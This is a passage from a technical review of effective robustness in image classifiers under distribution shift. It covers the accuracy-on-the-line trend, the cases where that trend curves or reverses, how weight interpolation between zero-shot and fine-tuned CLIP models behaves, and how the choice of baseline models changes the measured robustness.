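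Real models come close to meeting both conditions. Mania and Sra examined 66 ImageNet classifiers that Recht and colleagues had tested. For every pair, the probability that the weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong was below 9%, and for 76% of the pairs it was below 5%. For every set of three models, they also compared how often each mixed pattern of right and wrong answers (say, only the best model right) occurs on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2. In all 274,560 comparisons, the frequency on V2 was between 0.69 and 1.38 times the frequency on ImageNet, give or take less than one percentage point.

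These conditions guarantee only a rough line, but the actual fit is closer, with no model more than about one point off the line on the probit scale. The probit scale may not be special, though, because two straight pieces on the unscaled axes fit almost as well (R² of 0.997, compared with 0.998 for the probit line).

On this account, a new model can leave the line because its mistakes differ from those of the baseline models. Mania and Sra guessed that this was true of the newly released CLIP but did not test it. They also could not say whether the other models are so alike because of their training data, their architectures or something else.

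### Shifts without a clear line

The least predictable shift in the tests by Miller and colleagues was Camelyon17, in which a classifier must detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue images from several hospitals. The shifted images come from a hospital outside the training set and differ mostly in how the laboratory stained and scanned the tissue. Models with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. The variation was still large after the team averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship between reference and shifted accuracy, and strong data augmentation reduced the variation without removing it.

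One suspected cause is that pictures from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a large test set contains fewer independent examples than pictures. The team simulated this with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few pictures. Filling the test set with these copies increased the spread of accuracies under distribution shift much more than filling the training set with them.

They found a clearer cause for the poor fit on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise. The usual noise test changes every pixel independently and by the same typical amount, so the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction of the data. In natural pictures, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the data vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Isotropic noise barely affects the directions with a lot of variation but swamps those with little. Two classifiers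 with the same reference accuracy can rely on different directions, so they can lose very different amounts of accuracy.

In the Gaussian setting, the trend stays linear if the shift multiplies the whole covariance (the table of how the input values vary together) by one factor, but not if it adds the same variance in every direction, as isotropic noise does. Miller and colleagues tested this by generating noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.93 with this matched noise and 0.44 with isotropic noise. This is the best experimental support for their theory, because the theory predicted which of two similar corruptions would produce a linear trend. The team left open why the same corruptions give a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

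On ImageNet-A, the trend bends at about ResNet-50's level, probably because the dataset keeps only pictures that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong and models tend to get the same pictures wrong. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 rarely get a picture right that it gets wrong, so their accuracy on ImageNet-A is close to zero. Stronger classifiers can recognise some of the pictures, so their accuracy begins to climb. A single line through all the points would misjudge models at both ends. The filter also breaks the independence assumption in the Gaussian setting, because the dataset's builders used a model's answers to choose the shift.

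### Curved and inverse trends

The trend can also bend when the shift changes the mixture of groups in the data. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets. Typically, 90% of the training pictures belonged to a majority group and 10% to a minority group, while the shifted test set was split evenly between the two. In three of the datasets, the group was correlated with the label. For example, most cats might be indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a model could use the background to guess the animal. Researchers call this a spurious correlation because it helps on the training distribution but does not define the class.

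Suppose a model comes to rely more on the background, so that its accuracy rises from 90% to 95% on the majority and falls from 60% to 50% on the minority. Its reference accuracy rises from 87% to 90.5%, and its shifted accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5%. When Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, they found that the models lay on a narrow, moon-shaped curve. Along part of the curve, gains for the majority came with losses for the minority. The curve appeared across architectures, training lengths and several methods designed to resist distribution shift.

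The probit scale straightened the trend on the three datasets without a spurious correlation, but not on the three that had one. To test why, Liang and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious correlation while holding constant the number of training images and the sizes of the groups. The curve bent more as the correlation became stronger. They regard this as an extension of the earlier findings, since shifted accuracy remains highly predictable even though the trend is not linear.

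Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks, pretrained on the tissue images in Camelyon17, that differed only in their pretraining seed. They froze each network and retrained its last layer from scratch with ten seeds, for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They repeated this with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and penalises them for relying on the same features, which gave another 24,000 classifiers with a much wider range of accuracies.

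Among the ordinary classifiers that shared a frozen network, longer training tended to raise reference accuracy slightly and lower accuracy on the new hospital's pictures. This pattern is hard to see without magnifying the plots because the differences in reference accuracy were so small. It was obvious among the 24,000 diverse classifiers, where shifted accuracy first rose with reference accuracy, then peaked and fell.

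A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off on any dataset. Teney and colleagues showed how a study could miss it. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks in one plot, the downhill trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as in the earlier study. They argue that researchers who compare many architectures, each trained to completion, sample only a small part of the possible combinations of accuracies.

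The 24,000 classifiers are weaker evidence about practice because the method forced them to be unusual. They show that models with higher shifted accuracy and lower reference accuracy exist, but not that normal training would produce them. The experiments on five further datasets partly address this objection because they used standard architectures and well-known training methods and recorded every epoch. Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations, to varying extents, on four of the five. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds against misleading backgrounds, the epoch with the best reference accuracy often did not have the best shifted accuracy. In the earlier table, fine-tuning CLIP's last layer similarly raised accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it on ImageNet-R.

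Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the trend can reverse when the training data contains wrong labels, the model memorises them, and the data has many features irrelevant to the task. To fit a wrong label exactly, a model has to put some weight on irrelevant details of that example. When there are many irrelevant features, these weights do little harm on the reference data but a lot of harm when a shift moves many of those features in an unfavourable direction at once. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error under shift that grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. Their proof assumes that the shift points partly against the classifier's weights, so it drops the independence assumption that Theorem 1 relies on. More training data can worsen the problem, because at a fixed rate of wrong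 labels the model has more of them to memorise.

In their experiment on satellite images, the region of the world was correlated with the label in the training set but not in the test set. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks with various settings. Reference and shifted accuracy were inversely correlated when half the training labels were subject to noise and the networks fitted all the labels perfectly. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and the fit was imperfect, for example because of early stopping. So the spurious correlation alone was not enough to reverse the trend.

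*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined shifts in which the relationship between a data source and the label changes, and measured accuracy on the group on which the model did worst. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the size of the shift predicted worst-group accuracy under the shift well, but worst-group accuracy on the reference data predicted it poorly.

### What ρ means when the fit is poor

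Linear regression fits a line to any set of points, so ρ can be calculated even when models don't follow a common trend. On Camelyon17, a line might predict 75% shifted accuracy for a model at 95%. Ordinary models at that level would then have ρ values from −25 to +20, so a ρ of 10 would not show that a new training method improved robustness. It therefore makes sense to compare ρ with the baseline models' scatter around the line. That scatter is about one point on ImageNet-V2, but with isotropic noise on CIFAR-10, the line leaves more than half of the variation in shifted accuracy unexplained.

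A curved trend causes a different problem, because a line fitted to it has systematic errors. Liang and colleagues warn that predictions from a line will tend to be too high when the data contain spurious correlations. Ordinary models would then have a negative ρ, and a model could appear to gain robustness merely by moving to a part of the range where the line fits better. A curve can replace the line, since the definition of ρ allows β to be any function.

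When shifted accuracy falls as reference accuracy rises, ρ can mislead even if the trend fits perfectly. Suppose that a developer stops fine-tuning early and loses one point of reference accuracy but gains five points of shifted accuracy, exactly as the trend predicts. The model's τ is 5, but its ρ is 0 because ρ measures only departures from the trend, not the gain from choosing a better point along it.

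### Does a clean line mark a weak test?

A good fit makes ρ easier to interpret, but some researchers see it as a sign that the test set does too little to penalize reliance on misleading features. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a test of robustness to spurious correlations should contain a misleading feature that helps models on the reference data and hurts them on the shifted data. Models that rely more on the feature would then gain reference accuracy and lose shifted accuracy, and the rising line would disappear. If the line persists, the benchmark has probably not changed the feature enough to lower the accuracy of models that use it. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization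 Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one condition is that the correlation between the misleading feature and the label must reverse or become much weaker on the shifted data.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the concern with a set of chest X-rays for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube can do well on these X-rays and on those from other hospitals that treat patients the same way, but it will fail on undiagnosed patients, the ones who need it. The team audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used benchmark suites, and found a clean rising trend in most of them. They recommend preferring benchmarks without such a trend. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations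 Benchmarks* (2024) makes a related argument, that a benchmark for spurious correlations must be one on which ordinary training fails.

In a follow-up study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used an optimisation procedure called OODSelect to search for a subset of a given size on which reference and shifted accuracy were as inversely correlated as possible. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole shifted set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of its 71,433 images. On most of the test set, then, models with better reference accuracy tended to do worse.

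Any procedure that searches for a negative correlation may find one by chance, so the team used some models to choose the subset and different models to measure the correlation on it. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the two groups of models had different types of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets of the most misclassified pictures showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The size of the reversed subsets varied a lot. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest clearly reversed subset had 250 of 3,929 pictures. The preprint stated that the positive correlation is "often" a product of pooling different kinds of examples, while the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference says that it "can be".

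The main opposing view, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues, is that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on the shifted data as a whole. If cows stand on grass nearly everywhere, using the grass is a sensible way to recognise cows. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that an average can hide serious harm to a particular group of patients or users. Both positions can be right, because they concern different questions. A test set on which models' accuracies follow a clean line can show a model's overall accuracy on next year's pictures, but not whether the model relies on chest tubes.

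In the satellite experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, models trained with clean labels showed a positive trend even though the training set contained a deliberate spurious correlation that the test set lacked. A positive trend is therefore weak evidence that a test set is free of misleading features.

Effective robustness works best as a measure where the baseline models follow a tight line, but the argument implies that those shifts are the least likely to reveal reliance on misleading features. ImageNet-V2, with an R² of 0.996, is the clearest example. A high ρ there shows that a model copes unusually well with a replica of ImageNet, but it is little evidence of whether the model relies on shortcuts that work on both sets.

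Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested zero-shot models that connect images with text, as CLIP does, on the subsets that reversed the trend for other models. The correlation between reference and shifted accuracy stayed positive for these models, at between 0.62 and 1.00 depending on the dataset. The researchers caution against reading this as robustness because the models had not been fitted to the reference data. Both sets may have been equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar if the public datasets were in their training data.

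## What did effective robustness show about interpolating weights?

Zero-shot CLIP lies far above the line of ImageNet-trained models, and fine-tuning pulls it back towards that line. Radford and colleagues saw this even with the mildest kind of fine-tuning, training only a new last layer on ImageNet's labelled pictures. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose clearly on ImageNet-V2 and hardly changed on the two video sets, but it fell on the other four. The drop was smallest on ImageNet-A (1.9 points) and larger on ImageNet-Sketch (2.8), ObjectNet (3.8) and ImageNet-R (4.7).

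They also trained the last layer on much smaller samples, from one to 128 pictures per class. ρ shrank as they used more labelled pictures, and with the full training set it was similar to the ρ of the best earlier ImageNet models. With 16 pictures per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse under shift, so higher reference accuracy can't explain the difference. But the comparison changes two things, because the new layer is trained on labelled pictures and also replaces the classifier that CLIP builds from class descriptions.

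### How robustness disappears during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues calculated ρ after every epoch of fine-tuning instead of only at the end. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned six networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted test set. In another, they used Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are large ResNets pretrained on JFT, Google's internal dataset of 300 million labelled images. They fine-tuned these on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. For comparison, they trained networks with the same architectures from random weights.

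The networks that started from random weights stayed near the line throughout training. For the pretrained networks, ρ started near zero, rose to a peak, then shrank. By the end of training it was gone on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet the same fine-tuned model kept some of it, and the team does not know why. Changing the learning rate, changing the loss function, or training only the last layer made little difference.

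Part of this rise and fall comes from the measure itself. If a model lost no accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, its ρ, measured against the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, would be 2.5 points at 10% accuracy, 12.0 at 50%, 7.7 at 90% and 4.7 at 95%. So ρ would rise and fall during training even if the model were perfectly robust throughout. When the team divided each model's ρ by that of a perfectly robust model at the same accuracy, the peak disappeared, leaving a mostly steady decline.

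The decline in effective robustness is real, at least for CLIP. Fine-tuning takes CLIP's ρ on ImageNet-V2 from 5.8 to about zero, while the ceiling on ρ drops only from 11.9 to 9.3 points as ImageNet accuracy rises from 76.6% to 86.2%.

Andreassen and colleagues also tested Mania and Sra's guess that models leave the line when their mistakes differ from those of other models. Every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet pictures. A BiT model stopped at its peak ρ got 237 of these right, about 10%, across 198 classes. Zero-shot CLIP got about 8% right. After complete fine-tuning, BiT's mistakes looked much more like those of other models. Fine-tuned CLIP's mistakes remained unusual even though its ρ was close to zero, so unusual mistakes alone don't produce a high ρ.

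The team then looked for ways to keep ρ high at high reference accuracy. None of these worked:

- They mixed pictures from the pretraining data into fine-tuning, so that the network would not forget them. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 normally dropped from 69% to 39% on ImageNet, and with the mixture it kept 63%. Its ρ on CIFAR-10.1 did not improve.
- They kept the pretrained last layer by matching CIFAR-10's ten classes to ImageNet classes, in case starting with a random last layer did the damage.
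- They added a penalty for moving that layer's weights away from their pretrained values. A small penalty had no effect on ρ, and a large one kept the model from reaching high accuracy.
- They gradually removed the easy pictures, because training only on hard ones had raised ρ. Training on hard pictures alone had also lowered reference accuracy, and the gradual version made no difference to ρ.

The mixture experiment is the most informative failure because it shows that a network can keep most of its old ability and still lose its advantage on the new task's shifted images.

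### Interpolating a large CLIP model

Later in 2021, Wortsman and colleagues tried averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Their main experiments use ViT-L/14@336px, the best of the CLIP models. They fine-tuned all its layers on ImageNet for ten epochs, with the zero-shot classifier as the initial last layer, and then interpolated. The table gives the accuracy of the model at α = 0.5 and its lead in points over the two models it averages.

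| Test set | Interpolated, α = 0.5 | Lead over fine-tuned | Lead over zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 86.8 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 79.5 | +2.7 | +9.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.4 | +9.6 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 64.7 | +6.8 | +3.8 |
| ObjectNet | 71.1 | +7.8 | +2.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 79.9 | +14.5 | +2.2 |
| Average of the five shifts | 76.9 | +8.3 | +3.5 |

The averaged model beats both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on all six test sets. Across the shifts, the zero-shot model averages 73.4% and the fine-tuned model 68.6%. The size of the averaged model's lead over each varies, however. On ImageNet-V2 the zero-shot model is the weaker of the two, so most of the gain is over that model. On ImageNet-R the zero-shot model already scores 89.0%, and interpolation mainly recovers the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

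Interpolation also helps when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, but the gain is smaller. At α = 0.5, average accuracy under distribution shift is 75.9%, compared with 72.6% for the fine-tuned classifier, but ImageNet accuracy is 1.5 points lower. At α = 0.8, average accuracy under shift is 2.2 points higher than the fine-tuned classifier's, and ImageNet accuracy is no lower.

### Reading the scatter plot

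Papers on this subject usually show such results on the same kind of plot used to fit the baseline trend, with ImageNet accuracy on the x-axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the y-axis. ImageNet-trained models form a rising line low in the plot. Zero-shot CLIP models of different sizes form another line well above it, and a model's ρ is its height above the lower line.

Fine-tuning raises CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, which moves its point to the right, but it also moves the point down. Increasing α from 0 to 1 traces a curve from the zero-shot point to the fine-tuned point. The curve first rises to the right, above both endpoints, and then drops steeply towards the fine-tuned point.

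Calculating the distances requires a baseline trend for the average of the five shifts. Crabbé and colleagues fitted one to the models of Taori and colleagues, with slope 0.76, intercept −1.49 and a correlation of 0.99. Applying their line to the accuracies that Wortsman and colleagues report gives the following values.

| α | ImageNet accuracy | Average shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | ρ |
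|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 35.7 | 37.7 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 39.7 | 35.8 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 44.6 | 32.5 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 46.8 | 30.6 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 48.5 | 28.4 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 48.9 | 25.2 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 47.6 | 21.0 |

Shifted accuracy peaks near α = 0.35 and ImageNet accuracy peaks between 0.6 and 0.7, while ρ falls along the whole curve. A point can have high shifted accuracy without being far above the line, because the line also rises with ImageNet accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

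The coin-flip program described earlier, which mixes the answers of two classifiers at random, also gains ρ without any real improvement. Interpolation does better. A coin flip between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP would score 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifts, 5.4 and 5.9 points below the interpolated model. Wortsman and colleagues found that interpolation beat the coin flip for every α they tried, on ImageNet and on each of the five shifts.

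### Other shifts and other pretrained models

The team repeated the comparison on six more shifts. They fine-tuned only the last layer for the two video sets and the whole network for the others. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for iWildCam, which is scored by macro F1. This score gives rare and common species equal weight.

| Shifted set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Interpolated, α = 0.5 | Lead over fine-tuned |
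|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | +2.1 |
| FMoW satellite pictures, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | +3.5 |
| iWildCam wildlife pictures | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | +6.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | +9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | +23.2 |

Reference performance fell by at most 0.3 points, and in several cases it rose. On YTBB-Robust, the interpolated model beats the fine-tuned model by 23.2 points but trails the zero-shot model by 6.1, so interpolation recovers most of what fine-tuning lost. The satellite and wildlife results are more surprising, because averaging zero-shot CLIP's weights into the fine-tuned model improves results under shift even though zero-shot CLIP is very poor at both tasks.

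Wortsman and colleagues also tested ALIGN and BASIC, which, like CLIP, were trained on captioned pictures, and a JFT model, which was trained on Google's labelled pictures. They turned the JFT model into a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by matching 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes by hand. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy over the five shifts.

| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Interpolated, α = 0.5 |
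|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (smaller) | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.6 / 73.4 | 86.2 / 68.6 | 86.8 / 76.9 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| JFT ViT-H | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

In every row, the interpolated model beats the fine-tuned one under shift. For ALIGN and the JFT model, α = 0.5 lowers ImageNet accuracy by about two points, so those comparisons are not at equal reference accuracy. A larger α fixes this but leaves a smaller gain. At α = 0.8, the interpolated JFT model is 0.2 points below the fine-tuned one on ImageNet and 2.2 points above it under shift. Fine-tuning alone also raised average shifted accuracy, slightly for ALIGN and by 4.5 points for the JFT model.

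### The learning rate can matter as much as the method

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, with many settings. The two runs mentioned earlier, which differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 under shift, used learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for ten epochs. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet and reduced it by 8 under shift. A developer who tunes the learning rate on ImageNet would therefore tend to pick a less robust model without noticing.

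This also affects how large the gain from interpolation looks. Ordinary fine-tuning gave low robustness at the team's default learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and interpolation's lead would be smaller against a model fine-tuned with a gentler setting. The more demanding comparison is therefore with fine-tuned models from all the settings the team tried. The team varied the learning rate and the number of epochs, stopped training early, and penalised movement away from the zero-shot weights. None of these choices produced a model better than those on the interpolation curve.

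The only methods that matched the curve also averaged weights. An exponential moving average updates a running mean at each training step by multiplying it by a decay factor k and adding 1 − k times the current weights. If the mean starts at the zero-shot weights, their share of it after T steps is kᵀ. Ten epochs on ImageNet with 512 images per step take about 25,000 steps, so with k = 0.99997 the zero-shot weights keep a 47% share. This is the same as interpolating with α = 0.53 between the zero-shot weights and an average of the weights along the training path.

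### Why averaging helps

Interpolation is easiest to analyse when only the last layer changes, because it then averages the two models' class scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that, on images where the models disagree, the averaged scores more often give the fine-tuned model's answer on ImageNet and the zero-shot model's answer on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2.

This happens because the two models' margins differ. A model's margin on a picture is the gap between its highest class score and the next highest, and when the two models are averaged, the one with the larger margin tends to determine the prediction. The fine-tuned model has larger margins on ImageNet and the zero-shot model has larger ones under shift, so the average usually follows the more suitable model without identifying the kind of picture.

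The benefit is therefore not limited to averaging weights. The team averaged the class scores of zero-shot CLIP with those of an unrelated Noisy Student network. This raised average accuracy on the shifted datasets from 62.3% for the Noisy Student network alone to 75.9%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Unlike interpolating weights, this method requires running two models on every image.

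The explanation is less complete when fine-tuning changes all the layers. Averaging weights would still give the same result as averaging scores if the network's output changed linearly along the path between the two sets of weights. In practice the two averages differ, though both give good results. Wortsman and colleagues do not resolve how the shape of the path relates to accuracy under shift.

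The benefit of interpolation also depends on the fine-tuning method. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, covered parts of each training image with patches from other images and trained the model to preserve the pretrained model's internal representation of the patched images. This gave better average shifted accuracy than earlier methods, but interpolating their model with the zero-shot one hardly improved the trade-off between reference and shifted accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their method produces a model essentially different from one produced by ordinary fine-tuning. It's also possible that a model that has lost less during fine-tuning has less to regain through interpolation.

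### Three claims about robustness

Saying that interpolation "preserves robustness" can mean that the interpolated model is more robust than a fine-tuned model with about the same reference accuracy, that it lies above the line of ImageNet-trained models, or that it is at least as robust as the zero-shot model. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Wortsman and colleagues' most prominent claim is that the interpolated model is better than the fine-tuned model, and it is the claim their figures support best. At α = 0.4, the large CLIP model scores 86.2% on ImageNet, the same as the fine-tuned model, but its average shifted accuracy is 77.3% instead of 68.6%. Because the reference accuracies are equal, any baseline trend predicts the same shifted accuracy for both models, so the difference in ρ is 8.7 points whichever baseline models one uses. The main reservation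 is that the fine-tuned model's performance depends on the learning rate.

The paper defines a robust model as one with positive effective robustness (ρ), so calling the interpolated model robust means that it lies above the line of ImageNet-trained models. At α = 0.5, its average ρ over the five shifts is 28.4 points, far more than the scatter of the baseline models could produce. But the fine-tuned model is also well above the line, at 21.0, so a positive ρ does not distinguish interpolation from ordinary fine-tuning. Crabbé and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP models typically keep about half the effective robustness of their zero-shot versions. The largest Noisy Student network, which is unrelated to CLIP but trained on 300 million extra images, also has a ρ of about 20.

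The models differ more clearly on ImageNet-V2. Measured against the line from Andreassen and colleagues, the fine-tuned model has a ρ of about zero, and the interpolated model at α = 0.5 has a ρ of 1.8 points. That is more than the one point or so by which ordinary models stray from the line, but much less than zero-shot CLIP's 5.8 points.

Wortsman and colleagues report that interpolation improves accuracy under shift by 1 to 9 points over the zero-shot model. That range comes from choosing the best α separately for each test set. At α = 0.5, the gains run from 0.4 to 9.0 points. These accuracy gains correspond to a positive τ with the zero-shot model as the starting point. Measured by ρ, however, the zero-shot version is more robust than the interpolated one for all six models.

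| Model | ρ, zero-shot | ρ, interpolated (α = 0.5) | ρ, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 29.3 | 21.7 | 13.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 37.7 | 28.4 | 21.0 |
| ALIGN | 39.1 | 30.7 | 24.0 |
| JFT ViT-H | 33.0 | 29.3 | 23.5 |
| BASIC-M | 33.6 | 30.7 | 25.6 |
| BASIC-L | 37.5 | 33.0 | 26.6 |

These values again come from applying Crabbé and colleagues' line to the paper's accuracies. The interpolated model classifies more shifted images correctly than zero-shot CLIP, but its ImageNet accuracy is also ten points higher, and an ordinary model whose ImageNet accuracy rose that much would have gained even more under shift.

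The scale affects the size of this difference but not its direction. For the large CLIP model, the distance above the line on the logit scale falls from 1.60 for the zero-shot model to 1.26 for the interpolated one, while the share of predicted errors avoided falls only from 59% to 55%. Changing the baseline models could affect the result more than changing the scale does.

Many zero-shot CLIP models have outlier features, a few numbers in the image encoder's output that are far larger than the rest. Kurtosis, a statistic that measures how extreme these features are, drops when the model is fine-tuned on ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues also found that kurtosis closely tracked ρ as they interpolated between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. This suggests that the decline in ρ along the curve reflects a gradual change in the network, though it doesn't show that outlier features cause robustness.

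Interpolation does not always improve accuracy over the zero-shot model. At α = 0.5, BASIC-L averages 83.4% under shift, 0.7 points below its zero-shot accuracy, and CLIP loses accuracy on both video sets. In these cases the zero-shot model was already very good on the shifted images, and a smaller α would have kept more of its weights.

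## How does the choice of baseline models change the result?

A model with an effective robustness of 0 does as well on the shifted data as a baseline model with the same reference accuracy, so the choice of baseline models determines the expected accuracy. Taori and colleagues noted that for shifts other than the ones they studied, the expected accuracy could follow a different trend or depend on more than reference accuracy, for example on the architecture. A model that looks very robust against one baseline can look fragile against another.

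### Four baselines for the same model

The usual baseline models are trained only on the reference data. When measured against them, ρ includes the effect of everything else that went into a model, especially its pretraining data. A fine-tuned CLIP model can therefore have a high ρ even if the fine-tuning method did nothing to preserve robustness.

The baseline could also be zero-shot models, which follow their own trend. ρ would then show whether a model does as well under shift as a zero-shot model with the same reference accuracy. If the baseline were pretrained models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, a positive ρ would mean that a new method does better under shift than ordinary fine-tuning at the same reference accuracy.

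One can also fit a single trend to all available models. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) compared 89 varied models, including CLIP, on ImageNet pictures with and without the spurious cues typical of their class, such as water around an otter. Most models followed a common trend, but zero-shot CLIP was above it and adversarially trained models were below it. The drawback of pooling is that unusual models like these influence the trend they are compared with.

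The table applies all four baselines to the same three versions of the large CLIP model, using average accuracy over the five ImageNet shifts. Crabbé and colleagues fitted the line for ImageNet-only models. The other three lines are fitted to the logit accuracies of the six pretrained models that Wortsman and colleagues compared, using the zero-shot versions, the fine-tuned versions, or both. Six or twelve models are too few for a reliable trend, so these values are only illustrative.

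| Baseline models | Slope w | Intercept b | ρ, zero-shot | ρ, fine-tuned | ρ, interpolated (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on ImageNet | 0.76 | −1.49 | 37.7 | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| Six zero-shot models | 1.21 | −0.53 | 2.1 | −15.9 | −8.4 |
| Six fine-tuned models | 1.87 | −2.55 | 31.5 | −2.1 | 4.2 |
| Both groups pooled | 0.49 | 0.16 | 5.7 | −5.6 | 2.2 |

Depending on the choice of baseline models, the interpolated model is 28 points better than expected, 8 points worse, or about as good as expected, even though it classifies the same pictures correctly in each comparison. The line fitted to the pooled models is the hardest to interpret because it describes neither the zero-shot nor the fine-tuned group. It is nearly flat because the fine-tuned models have higher ImageNet accuracy than the zero-shot models but slightly lower average accuracy under shift.

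The three models rank in the same order in every row. The zero-shot model leads the interpolated one by 3.5 to 27 points, and the interpolated model leads the fine-tuned one by 6 to 8 points.

### Do pretrained models need their own line?

If fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch follow the same line, it makes no difference which of them sets the baseline. Miller and colleagues checked this with networks pretrained on ImageNet and found that pretraining raised both reference and shifted performance on all three tasks they tested. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images of FMoW, the pretrained networks were further along the same line as the networks trained from scratch.

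On iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. The dataset's training photographs of wildlife come from 243 cameras and the shifted ones from 48 others. A typical fine-tuned network has a ρ near 0 if pretrained models set the baseline, but if models trained from scratch set it, ρ is the gap between the two lines. The line fitted to 63 models trained from scratch had an R² of only 0.536, so it leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, while the line fitted to 66 pretrained models had an R² of 0.881.

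Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's many views of objects could help a network handle cameras in new places, but would be of little use on FMoW because satellite pictures are all taken from directly above. They did not test this.

The weight decay used in fine-tuning, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, also appeared to shift the trend of the fine-tuned models on iWildCam. On CIFAR-10, varying the strength of such penalties had moved models along the line without changing it. Describing an iWildCam baseline only as "fine-tuned models" is therefore incomplete, because two teams using different weight decay could fit different lines.

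The confidence intervals are wide because many species have ten or fewer pictures in the test set but count as much towards the macro F1 score as common ones. An earlier version of the dataset, which divided the training and reference test pictures differently, did not give a regular trend.

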